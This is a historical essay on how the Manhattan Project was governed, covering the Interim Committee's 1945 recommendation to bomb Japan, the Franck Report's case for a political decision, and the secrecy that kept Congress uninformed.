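# The 1946 transfer of atomic energy from military to civilian control in the United States

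## Who ran the Manhattan Project, and who knew about it

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei in a chain reaction, and one bomb dropped from one aircraft could wreck a city. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT, and the one that hit Nagasaki three days later with the force of about 21,000 tons (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). Within seventeen months of the Nagasaki bombing, the Army had handed the whole enterprise over to a civilian commission.

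Much of the cost of the bomb came from making the explosive. This could be either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor (then called a pile). Making either one required factories far beyond what a university could build. In December 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, estimated that the next stage, up to pilot plants, would cost four or five million dollars. A year later he estimated about $400 million for the entire programme. By February 1945 the government had spent $1.2 billion and the project employed 120,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Spending reached $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. The main sites were Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington State and the bomb laboratory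 at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

According to Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project*, the Army became involved for two practical reasons. The need for security favored one of the armed services, and the Army's Corps of Engineers knew how to handle very large construction projects. Neither reason implied that soldiers should decide what the bomb was for. Bush had suggested that the Army take over once full-scale construction began. The Corps set up its Manhattan District in the summer of 1942 and had taken over the research contracts by May 1943.

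### The chain of authority

From the start, President Franklin Roosevelt kept control of the decision to build a bomb and of foreign relations. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he told Bush on 9 October 1941 to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to come back to him before going on to production. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), the government's official account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, describes a meeting on 16 December 1941 which made clear that international relations were in the President's hands, with Bush responsible only for technical liaison.

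Under Roosevelt, a small circle known as the Top Policy Group dealt with broad policy. Its members were Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's Chief of Staff General George Marshall, Bush, and the chemist James Conant, who was president of Harvard and Bush's closest colleague in this work. Wallace was the only one of the five who held elected office. In June 1942 Bush and Conant sent the other three a plan for expanding the programme towards full-scale plants. All three approved it, and Bush passed it to Roosevelt, who returned it with his initials, which was the closest thing to a single decision to build the bomb.

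Stimson, as Secretary of War, linked this circle to the Army. On 17 September 1942 he put Brigadier General Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers in complete charge of the Army's part. According to a Department of Energy history of the Oak Ridge plant, Bush had wanted a committee that would hold the balance between scientists and soldiers and choose the officer in charge, but the Army made its appointment while people were still discussing the committee.

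The Military Policy Committee followed six days later. It had a civilian chairman, Bush, with Conant as his alternate, and two military members, Major General Wilhelm Styer and Rear Admiral William Purnell. Groves sat with them as executive officer. The committee's remit covered materials, research, production, strategy and tactics. Smyth writes that its creation in effect put every phase of the project under the control of these five men.

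The Military Policy Committee made engineering decisions itself but referred questions of funding, foreign policy and liability to the President, as its December 1942 *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* shows. In the report, Bush and his colleagues asked the President to include at least $315 million for the project in his estimates to Congress. They asked for clear instructions on how much to share with the British and, in due course, on the bomb's place in postwar international relations. They also asked for his authority to insure the contractors against every loss, because the reactors carried a very slight chance of destroying all life over a large area. The committee had cut back work on the centrifuge, one method of separating uranium, and was continuing with other methods of making the explosive.

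Groves ran the project from day to day. He set production schedules, secured raw materials and enforced secrecy. Smyth writes that Groves was also "to arrange for use of the bombs when the time came".

### Political and managerial, civilian and military

A *political decision* is a choice about ends and acceptable risks, made by people who answer to voters or their representatives. Roosevelt made one in June 1942 when he approved the expansion of the programme. A *managerial decision* is a choice about how to carry out a project, made by those appointed to run it. The decision to cut back work on the centrifuge was managerial.

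Other cases are harder to classify as questions of means or ends. The committee's December report raised doubts about putting the plutonium reactors at the Tennessee site, because of the danger to the surrounding population, and suggested an isolated site where only the plant's workers would be at risk. Choosing a site therefore also meant judging who should bear a grave danger, and appointed managers made that judgement because nobody who lived nearby could be told. The committee was also responsible for "plans for their use as a weapon", which concerned ends even more directly.

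Whether a decision is political or managerial does not depend on whether a civilian or a soldier makes it. Bush and Conant were civilians who worked mostly as managers, while Marshall was a soldier whom Roosevelt relied on for advice on the highest policy. *Civilian control* means control by officials outside the armed forces. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* recounts how Stimson exercised it in the spring of 1945, when he struck Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from a list of targets that a committee under Groves had drawn up. He did so in secret, and the public had no more say than if a general had made the decision. A reform that replaces a general with a civilian may therefore not address whether elected people are making the political choices.

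*Custody* is physical possession of nuclear weapons or their parts. The Manhattan District, for instance, had custody of the plutonium it produced. *Use authority* is the right to order that a weapon be used. Custody did not confer this right, which belonged to the President. Roosevelt agreed to limit it in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, when he promised Britain that neither country would use the bomb against a third without the other's consent.

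### How Congress paid

The American constitution gives Congress control of public money, but for its first years the project ran almost without its involvement. The War Department drew on money it already had, chiefly funds for the Corps of Engineers and a heading called "Expediting Production". By 1944 the project needed more than these funds could cover, so Stimson, Marshall and Bush explained the weapon, the programme and the cost to the three leaders of the House of Representatives, Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin, who agreed without reservation. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) quotes Groves's later description of the arrangement. Rayburn would learn in advance where in the spending bill the War Department had put the money, and the leaders would tell a few members of the Appropriations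 Committee that those items "should not be questioned".

Four senators also heard the secret: Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. That brought the total to seven of the 531 members of the two houses. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who searched for the paper trail, told the story in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and warned not to tell even his staff where he was going. Congress approved the $800 million request as "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of what was in the bill.

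A few members of Congress noticed the project anyway. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in the war effort, wanted to inspect the site in Washington State, but Stimson put him off. Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who often turned up at military installations to look for wasteful spending, was more stubborn. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson about rumours he had heard, including one that Conant and other scientists had sold the President on "breaking down the atom". He threatened to attack the project's budget and make his doubts public.

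Under Secretary Robert Patterson gave the War Department's reply when he and Groves met Engel and two friendlier colleagues, and he described the meeting to Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). Patterson, who supervised one of the two funds that paid for the project, told them that it was the Army's most secret and most important, that Bush and others of the highest quality stood behind it, and that he himself did not know its nature. Engel said that a member of the Appropriations Committee had a duty to ask what public money was for. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being", and suggested that a small, carefully chosen party from Congress might tour the two main plants. He was offering a way to check how well the managers spent the money without discussing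 its purpose. Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge with a handful of others.

Pry calls it a myth that Congress had no part in the project, and argues that the bomb would have been impossible without congressional leaders. He is right that Congress had a part: seven senior legislators from both parties knew what the money was for and could have refused it. But the other 524 members had no such choice, and the secrecy was partly aimed at them. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, points out that the Germans probably could not have stopped the project even if they had known about it, whereas Congress could have, by cutting the money or forcing a public debate. Project leaders feared Congress for that reason. They did obtain approval, but only from the seven legislators, whose voters could not hold them to account for it.

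In the preface to his official account, dated 1 July 1945, Smyth wrote that responsibility for the nation's policy rests on its citizens, who can discharge it wisely "only if they are informed". The public learned of the project five weeks later, with the news from Hiroshima.

### The Bush–Conant memorandum

Secrecy also limited the advice that reached the President. On 22 September 1944 Roosevelt called Bush to the White House without telling him the subject. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) lists the others present as Admiral William Leahy and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. It emerged that Roosevelt had just been settling postwar atomic policy with Churchill, and Bush felt unable to say what he thought American policy should be while Cherwell was in the room.

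Three days later Bush took his worries to Stimson. Bush (1944) records in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that he was "appalled" at how little advice Roosevelt had taken. He suspected that the President meant to hold the bomb jointly with Britain and use it to keep world peace, and he feared that this would drive the Soviet Union into a secret programme and lead to a clash, perhaps twenty years later. Stimson was inclined to agree, and was pessimistic about holding Roosevelt's attention long enough to get to the bottom of the subject. He still thought they should try, if only to make the record complete.

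On 30 September 1944, Bush and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum warning that the Soviet Union could have its own bomb in three or four years, and that far more powerful hydrogen bombs might follow. They argued that neither secrecy nor the Anglo-American monopoly would last. To prevent an arms race, they proposed free exchange of all scientific information on the subject, under an international organisation whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military facility in the world.

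Bush and Conant's forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little under five years after their memorandum, with some help from its spies. In the spring of 1945, Groves was still saying that the Soviets would need twenty years. But according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded the memorandum to Roosevelt. Roosevelt, in turn, did not show any of his advisers the paper that he and Churchill had agreed at Hyde Park, his home in New York State, days before the White House meeting. That paper called for utmost secrecy and rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb.

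### Truman learns the secret

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Wallace had known about the bomb as Vice President, but Truman, who succeeded him in January, knew only the little he had learned as a senator. Soon after Truman became President, Stimson mentioned the matter to him but did not pursue it. On 24 April Stimson wrote to ask for a talk about "a highly secret matter", explaining that he had not pressed it because of the strain Truman was under (Stimson, 1945, *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*). They met the next day, and Groves came in by a back door to avoid the reporters.

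Of the two papers Truman received, Groves's dealt with the project and the weapon. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, put the force of each bomb at 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and said that it should help to win the war sooner. The first would be ready about 1 August, and the target, he wrote, "is and was always expected to be Japan". The plan was already well advanced, and historians have argued ever since over how much it left Truman to decide. According to Burr, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that Truman made a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare, while Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used. Robert Norris holds that Truman decided not to override existing plans. The briefing papers fit Bernstein's and Norris's readings better, because neither paper presented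 the use of the bomb to Truman as an open question.

In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) told Truman that within four months the United States would in all probability have a weapon that could destroy a city. He warned that the country could not expect to remain the only one with such a weapon. Cheaper ways of making it would be found, smaller nations might build it in secret, and "civilization might be completely destroyed". Controlling it would require rights of inspection and controls inside each country such as nobody had ever contemplated. He said that whether to share the weapon, and on what terms, had become a primary question of foreign policy. Bush and Conant had told Stimson much of this seven months earlier.

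At the end of the paper, Stimson wrote that steps were under way to set up a select committee. Until full secrecy lifted, the committee would advise the War Department on preparing for the postwar problems. After that, it would recommend action to both the executive and the legislature. Its recommendations would go first to the President.

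## The Interim Committee recommends using the bomb

Truman agreed to the committee Stimson had described, and it first met on 9 May 1945. Stimson called it the Interim Committee because a permanent body would eventually take over atomic affairs. He chose the members with Truman's approval and chaired it himself.

All eight members were civilians, and five had ties to the project. Groves answered to Stimson, and George Harrison, the alternate chairman, was Stimson's special assistant on atomic matters. Bush and Conant had guided the programme since 1941, and Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of MIT, had worked with them in the government's wartime research organisation. The other three were Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy; William Clayton, an assistant secretary of state for economic affairs; and James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice. Byrnes held no office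 at the time and sat as Truman's personal representative. Truman made him Secretary of State in July.

Four physicists advised the committee as its Scientific Panel: Arthur Compton (Karl's brother), Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. All four held senior posts in the project's laboratories. Marshall and Groves were not members but attended several meetings.

Some teaching materials name the wrong chairmen. For example, the introduction to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House* (1945) names Groves and Oppenheimer, neither of whom belonged to the committee. *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945), the record of the 19 July session, lists Harrison as acting chairman and Groves as present "by invitation".

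### What Stimson asked for

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes the official terms of reference. The committee was to report on "the whole problem of temporary war controls and later publicity", and to make recommendations on postwar research, development, controls and legislation. "War controls" might include the use of the bomb, but it would be an odd way to ask for advice on whether to bomb a city.

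R. Gordon Arneson, the young Army officer who kept the committee's notes, thought Stimson had deliberately left out the question of using the bomb. He told Johnson (1990), in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, that Stimson "did not ask their opinion about use" because he considered this a matter for himself and Marshall to take to the President. But two official histories, *The Manhattan Project* and the Department of Energy's account of the debate over the bomb, include advice on wartime use in the committee's task. In his article defending the bombings, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) described the task broadly enough to cover such advice.

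Arneson was speaking forty-four years after the event, but the written terms support him. So does the description of its work that the committee agreed on 31 May, when the members of the Scientific Panel wanted to know what they could tell their colleagues. They could say that the committee existed, that Stimson chaired it, and that it dealt with control, organisation, legislation and publicity. They could also say that they had "complete freedom to present their views on any phase of the subject", but they were not to name the committee's members. The description did not mention using the bomb against Japan.

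The committee probably drifted into the question of using the bomb, because its members could not discuss the bomb's postwar future for long without discussing how the world would first hear of it. A committee with clear instructions to advise on use would have had to ask how close Japan was to surrender and what else might bring surrender about, but Arneson's notes show no such inquiry.

### 31 May: the future of the bomb, then Japan

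The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists notes for eight Interim Committee meetings between 9 May and 19 July, the first three of them informal. The committee discussed using the bomb at its meetings of 31 May and 1 June, and again on 21 June.

On 31 May the members and the Scientific Panel met for more than five hours. Stimson wanted them to think about more than the war. He told them the bomb was a "revolutionary change in the relations in the universe" and might become "a Frankenstein which would eat us up". Oppenheimer described the weapons that might follow, up to hydrogen bombs with the force of ten million tons of TNT or more. Lawrence wanted the country to keep expanding its plants and build up a large stock of bombs and material.

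The main argument that morning was about the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer favoured a free exchange of information on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Marshall was unexpectedly sympathetic, and suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test. Byrnes objected that if the Americans told the Russians anything, even in general terms, Stalin would ask to become a partner. He wanted to push ahead with research and production to stay in front, while trying to improve relations with Moscow, and the others generally agreed with him. Bush and Conant had raised the same problem with Stimson eight months earlier, hoping to avoid an arms race, but the committee settled on something close to one. The discussion was political, in that people with different views argued about goals, and the view of Byrnes, the President's representative, prevailed.

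The committee discussed Japan mainly in the afternoon. Oppenheimer described the flash and the radiation, and thought it feasible to attack several places at once. Groves disliked the idea, partly because the project would lose the chance to learn from each bomb before dropping the next. After much discussion of targets, Stimson concluded, with broad agreement from the others, that the United States could give no warning and could not concentrate on a civilian area, but should make a profound psychological impression on as many of the inhabitants as possible.

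These aims conflict, and Conant proposed a target that appeared to reconcile them, "a vital war plant employing a large number of workers", with the workers' houses close around it. The plant made the target military, and the houses meant that people lived there. According to Burr, the historian Barton Bernstein reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since the people in those houses would include women and children. That seems right, because Conant's description made the houses part of what to look for in a target. If the factory had been the real object, they would have been a regrettable feature of the site.

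On the evidence of that week, Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, was more anxious to spare civilians than the civilian committee was. On 29 May, two days before he attended the meeting, he told Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy that the first bomb might be used on a purely military target, such as a large naval installation. If that did not bring a result, the United States could name several manufacturing centres and warn people to leave them before bombing any. He worried about the "opprobrium which might follow from an ill considered employment of such force". The committee's recommendation included none of these ideas.

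Groves also complained that afternoon about scientists of doubtful discretion and loyalty. The committee agreed that they could not be dismissed until the bomb had been used or, at the earliest, tested.

### The demonstration

Over lunch, between the two sessions that Arneson recorded, Lawrence suggested that demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese before using it on them might persuade them to surrender. *The Manhattan Project* gives the reasons for rejecting the idea: the bomb might fail to go off, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the aircraft, and the weapon would lose its shock value.

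In his 1947 article, Stimson added that the test in New Mexico could not prove that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode, and that the country had too few bombs to waste one. He thought that a warning or demonstration followed by a dud would have hurt the effort to obtain a surrender more than anything else.

The arguments against a demonstration were not equally strong. The concerns about prisoners and interception applied only to a demonstration announced in advance at a place the Japanese controlled, not to one held for observers in a desert or on an empty island. The fear of a dud was more serious, though it was partly a fear of embarrassment, and the project was about to test the more doubtful of its two designs in New Mexico. The shortage of bombs was a real constraint in early August, but less of one if the government was willing to wait a few weeks. The remaining argument,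 that a demonstration would lessen the bomb's shock, depended on a guess about how Japan's leaders would react, and nobody at the table had special knowledge of them.

The case against a demonstration may have been correct. But Stimson's claim that the committee "carefully considered" the alternatives is hard to reconcile with a lunch conversation that the secretary did not record. Two weeks later, the Scientific Panel returned to the subject in a short report and reached the same conclusion.

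### 1 June: the recommendation

The next day the committee heard from four industrialists whose companies had built or run the project's plants: Walter Carpenter of DuPont, James White of Tennessee Eastman, George Bucher of Westinghouse and James Rafferty of Union Carbide. It mainly wanted them to estimate how long the Soviet Union would need to build such plants, and it left the meeting believing that the United States had a lead of three to ten years.

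Byrnes then moved the recommendation on Japan, and the others agreed. They would advise Stimson that the final choice of target was "essentially a military decision", but that they currently thought the bomb should be used against Japan as soon as possible, on "a war plant surrounded by workers' homes", and without prior warning.

The committee deferred to the military in the opening clause, but largely withdrew that deference in the rest of the sentence by advising on the features of the target that would decide who died. The officers were left to find a city that fitted the description. Whether to kill the families of factory workers, and whether to give them a chance to leave first, are questions about ends and acceptable risks, which a soldier has no special competence to answer. The committee answered them, but its wording made the whole subject sound like a matter for specialists.

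Recommending that the bomb be used "as soon as possible" was also a political choice, because it meant that the government would not hold the bomb back while it tried other ways of ending the war. The Soviet Union had promised in February to enter the war against Japan within about three months of Germany's defeat, and some officials wanted to tell the Japanese that they could keep their Emperor. No one asked the committee to decide whether the United States should use the bomb at all, and it did not compare the bomb with these alternatives. Stimson later wrote that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard the President or "any other responsible member of the government" suggest that atomic energy should not be used in war.

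Stimson also did not treat the final choice of target as a purely military matter. He kept Kyoto off the list against Groves's wishes, and in July he defended this to Truman on political grounds, arguing that bombing the old capital might turn the Japanese towards Russia. Groves, who took the committee's phrase about a military decision literally, still regarded Kyoto's exclusion as "interference" in an interview of about 1963, reproduced in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

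When Stimson reported to Truman on 6 June, Truman said that Byrnes had already told him about the meetings, and seemed highly pleased with them. Stimson also said he was anxious that the ordinary bombing of Japan might leave no city intact enough to show what the new weapon could do. He was also worried that the United States would get a reputation for outdoing Hitler in atrocities. He recorded both worries together and apparently saw no conflict between them.

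### 21 June, and Bard's change of mind

When the committee met on 21 June, it had the Scientific Panel's report, which found no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The committee reaffirmed its position but changed the wording slightly. The target was now to be a military installation or war plant with homes or other buildings "most susceptible to damage" around or beside it, and the text no longer mentioned workers. Stimson used this later version when he published the recommendation in 1947 but dated it 1 June, so the American public did not learn from him that the committee had first described the houses as workers' homes.

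The committee did change its position on one point. According to *The Manhattan Project*, it now wanted Truman to tell Stalin and Churchill, when he met them in July, that the Americans had a new weapon and meant to use it on Japan. Three weeks earlier it had wanted to tell the Russians nothing until the first bomb had fallen.

Bard had gone along with the recommendation of 1 June. On 27 June, a few days before he left the Navy Department, he sent Stimson a one-page dissent, *Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard, Undersecretary of the Navy* (Bard, 1945). He wrote that Japan should have some warning, "say two or three days in advance of use". He cited the United States' position as a great humanitarian nation and its people's sense of fair play, and he felt that the Japanese government might be looking for an opening to surrender.

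Bard suggested that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast after the July conference. They would explain Russia's position, tell the Japanese something about the bomb, and pass on any assurances Truman wanted to give about the Emperor and the treatment of Japan after surrender. Bard admitted that he could not tell whether this would work and did not think anyone else in the country could either, but he saw little to lose by trying.

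That is a better argument than his appeal to fair play. The case against a demonstration had rested on predictions about Japanese behaviour, and Bard replied that these were worth very little and the stakes were enormous. A general warning need not have named a city, so it would hardly have increased the danger to prisoners and aircraft, though the risk of a dud remained. His opponents could also have replied that such an approach might look like weakness and stiffen the Japanese army's resistance, and Bard had no evidence to rule that out. But he had noticed that the bomb and the terms of surrender were part of one decision, while the committee had been considering only the bomb. He did not oppose using the bomb if the approach failed.

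### Civilian review or ratification

The committee was arguably a real civilian review. A cabinet officer led it, the President had his own representative on it, and the members disagreed openly about Russia. The scientists could speak on any subject, and Lawrence's suggestion received an answer. The U.S. Army's history of the decision stresses that Truman made it himself, relying heavily on his most trusted advisers. On this view, the committee gave a new President with no background in the subject his advisers' considered opinion.

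Groves, however, later said that the committee's purpose was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. Groves liked to present himself as the man who had really run things, and Wellerstein warns that his recollections are excessively self-justifying. But Arthur Compton, who had less reason to belittle the committee, also remembered the use of the bomb as "a foregone conclusion" from the start.

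The dates support them. In February the military had picked the Pacific island of Tinian as the base for the bombers. The *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945) records that by 11 May a group of officers and scientists reporting to Groves had met at Los Alamos to discuss which cities to attack and the psychological effect of doing so. Oppenheimer took part in the meeting, which was held in his office, and advised the Interim Committee three weeks later. Everything the committee recommended about Japan fitted plans already under way, and Stimson wrote that he had reached the same conclusions independently. Stimson's intervention over Kyoto changed which city was bombed, but it is difficult to name anything about the first use of the bomb that would have been different if the committee had never met.

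The Interim Committee deliberated about the bomb's future and went on to prepare a draft law for the postwar control of atomic energy, but it only ratified the existing plan to use the bomb on Japan.

The committee's make-up partly explains this. Most of the members had a stake in the project and would have found it very hard to recommend against using the bomb. Nearly all the information they heard came from people who worked on the bomb or supplied the project. The State Department sent its specialist in economic affairs, although its second-ranking official, Joseph Grew, had been ambassador in Tokyo for ten years. Grew was then urging Truman to reassure the Japanese about the Emperor. Hearing from him might not have changed the recommendation, but the members would have had to argue for it against someone who knew Japan.

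The committee could only advise Stimson, who was free to ignore it, and a member who disagreed could write to him, as Bard did. No member held elected office or had to explain himself to Congress, which did not know that the committee existed. The committee was accountable to voters only through Truman, and this depended on his understanding what his advisers had recommended. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and not at women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". Most scholars doubt that he could have believed this. Wellerstein thinks that he did believe it because he had misunderstood the recommendation, which would mean that he did not know about the workers' houses.

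## The Franck Report and the scientists' case for a political decision

While the Interim Committee was settling its advice on Japan, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the Met Lab) were preparing the case against it. By the end of 1944 they had largely finished their job of working out how to produce plutonium, so they had time to think about the years after the war while their colleagues at Los Alamos were still racing to assemble the bombs. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, recounts that the younger Met Lab scientists held seminars on the subject despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes.

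James Franck, who headed the lab's chemistry division, had already watched scientists bring a new weapon into a war. In the German army during the First World War he worked on chlorine gas attacks, and later he tested gas masks in Berlin. He shared the 1925 Nobel Prize in Physics, and in 1933 he publicly resigned his professorship in protest at the Nazi laws against Jews. According to von Hippel (2010), in *James Franck*, he joined the Manhattan Project on one condition. If no other country had built the bomb by the time the Americans had one ready, he wanted the right to give his views on its use to someone at the highest level of policymaking. (Von Hippel, himself a physicist, is Franck's grandson.)

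On 2 June 1945 Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab and sat on the Scientific Panel, told his staff about the Interim Committee. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), he also told them what the committee had recommended the day before. Byers thinks he left out the recommendations, and she is probably right, because the scientists went on to write about the use of the bomb as an open question.

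Franck drafted a memorandum on 5 June. The next day Compton set up six panels on the postwar implications of nuclear energy and put Franck in charge of the one on social and political questions. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. Rabinowitch wrote most of the report and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan. The panel finished it on 11 June.

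### Why only an agreement would protect the country

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) examined how the United States could protect itself once other countries had the bomb. Scientists had often found a defence against the weapons they invented, but they could promise none against this one. The report considered the alternatives to an international agreement and rejected each of them.

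The Franck Report argued that secrecy would preserve the American lead for only a few years. British scientists knew nearly as much as the Americans, the French could catch up quickly, and the Russians had understood the basic facts by 1940. In peacetime, the project's scientists would scatter to universities and continue related research.

The United States could not monopolize uranium either. Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but Czechoslovakia had others, and the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land. The Franck Report considered the chance that so large a country had no big deposits too small to rely on.

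The Franck Report warned that although American industry could build more and better bombs than any rival, a country with fewer bombs could still strike first. It might hide them in every major American city and set them off together. The report estimated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles or more, and that 500 well-chosen square miles held enough people and factories to cripple the nation. A rival that feared being outgunned would be more tempted to attack early. Without an agreement, the only protection the report could suggest was to break up the big cities and spread their population and industry across the country, which it admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

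The remaining option was an international agreement, and the Franck Report argued that only a lack of mutual trust stood in its way. The first use of the bomb therefore mattered a great deal. If the United States built the bomb in secret and dropped it without warning, other governments would hardly trust an American proposal to abolish it. The report compared the bomb with poison gas. The United States held large stocks of gas but did not use them, and recent polls showed that the public would disapprove of using gas even to end the war with Japan sooner.

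The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." It could still use the bomb against Japan later if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a named area.

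The Franck Report's argument is weakest in its step from shared fear of atomic war to international agreement. The report said that no paper agreement would be enough. It called for either an international board with agents at the mines to ration uranium ore, or exact bookkeeping on every pound of it. The Soviet government might have feared atomic war as much as anyone and still have refused to admit foreign inspectors.

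### The pessimist's reasons for waiting

The Franck Report also made a case for holding back the bomb that did not depend on trusting Stalin. Anyone who thought an agreement hopeless, it argued, had even more reason to hold back, quite apart from humanitarian considerations. The arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the Americans revealed that they had the bomb, and if the race was inevitable, the country in the lead should want it to start as late as possible. The report predicted that new methods of turning common uranium and thorium into explosive would provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, other countries would have to rely on guesswork, without knowing that the bomb worked.

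This reasoning counts against a demonstration as well as against bombing Japan. The Franck Report recommended a demonstration only to readers who believed an international agreement on nuclear weapons was possible, and recommended that the others keep the bomb secret, though people usually remember it as a plea for a demonstration.

The Franck Report admitted that keeping the bomb secret might fail. The public might not support further work without seeing a result, information might leak, and other nations might grow suspicious of an American programme that continued in secret. These were serious difficulties. It is hard to imagine hiding so large a project through six years of peace, and Congress would have had to keep funding something that its members could not discuss.

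### "Military tacticians alone"

The Franck Report argued that, whatever view the government took of an international agreement, the country's "supreme political and military leadership" should weigh the use of the bomb, and that "the decision should not be left to military tacticians alone". Its summary urged the government to treat the use of the bomb as "a problem of long-range national policy rather than military expediency". Ten days earlier, the Interim Committee had called the choice of target "essentially a military decision".

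Franck and his colleagues said the decision was political, but they did not claim that scientists should make it. They wrote that they did not presume to speak with authority on national and international policy. They felt bound to speak because they were among the few citizens who knew of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

The Secretary of War and the President's own representative had already taken up the question, and the President would make the final decision. But Franck's group wanted politicians to do more than give their approval. It wanted them to compare the military value of the bomb with its effect on any later agreement. The Interim Committee had hardly done this, since it had discussed Russia and Japan separately, one in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

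The Franck Report also raised a problem of accountability that the committee had ignored. The public could not have an opinion about a weapon it had never heard of. A demonstration was an alternative to bombing a city, and it would also let the government take account of opinion at home and abroad before deciding about Japan. Other nations might then share the responsibility. Opening the decision to the public in this way is the best idea in the report, but it would have taken time, and the report did not estimate how many people would die in the war meanwhile.

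The Army objected to some of this and cut it. In January 1946, when scientists were lobbying Congress about atomic energy, Rabinowitch asked for permission to publish the report. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, lists the eight changes that the Manhattan District ordered in reply. The censor made some of them for technical reasons. He removed mentions of thorium, which Groves had been trying to buy up in secret. He also changed a description of the bomb from a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb to a thousand times, probably because "million" hinted at the hydrogen bomb.

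Other changes had nothing to do with technical secrets. The censor removed the statement that how the world first learned of the bomb would matter greatly, and the warning that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement. He changed "military tacticians alone" to "considerations, merely, of military tactics", so that the report no longer seemed to refer to particular people. He also cut the sentence about long-range national policy.

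He blacked out another sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could read it only after finding an original copy. In that sentence, the Franck Report warned that an early, unannounced attack might cause other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany". Wellerstein reported the wording in 2014, though he is not quite sure of the word "nascent". The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch had helped found, printed the censored version in May 1946. The Army had used its power over secrets to remove a passage about the limits of military judgement while Congress was deciding how much power over atomic energy the military should keep.

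### Compton's note and the Scientific Panel's answer

Franck went to Washington with Compton and Compton's deputy, Norman Hilberry, and on 12 June they tried to give the report to Stimson but had to leave it with an assistant. Von Hippel writes that Stimson was out of town, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an aide only pretended that he was. Franck had joined the project on the understanding that someone at the top would hear him, and this visit was the closest he came to such a hearing.

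In a covering note, Compton complained that the Franck Report did not mention "the probable net saving of many lives" from using the bomb. He also thought that if nobody used the bomb in the war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. He told Stimson that the Scientific Panel would consider the report and reply within days. Byers suspects that Compton wanted to blunt the report's effect, and she points out that the report did mention both considerations.

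The Franck Report said that the loss of trust after a surprise attack might outweigh the American lives it saved. Compton's criticism that the report neglected those lives still had some merit, because it never estimated how many were at stake. The committee apparently did not expect the bomb to save many. Franck had written in his draft that it would probably not shorten the war materially, and the final version expressed doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's resistance when its major cities were already largely in ashes. This was a military forecast by people in Chicago who had no special knowledge of Japan. The Japanese government announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, though historians still argue about how much the bomb had to do with it.

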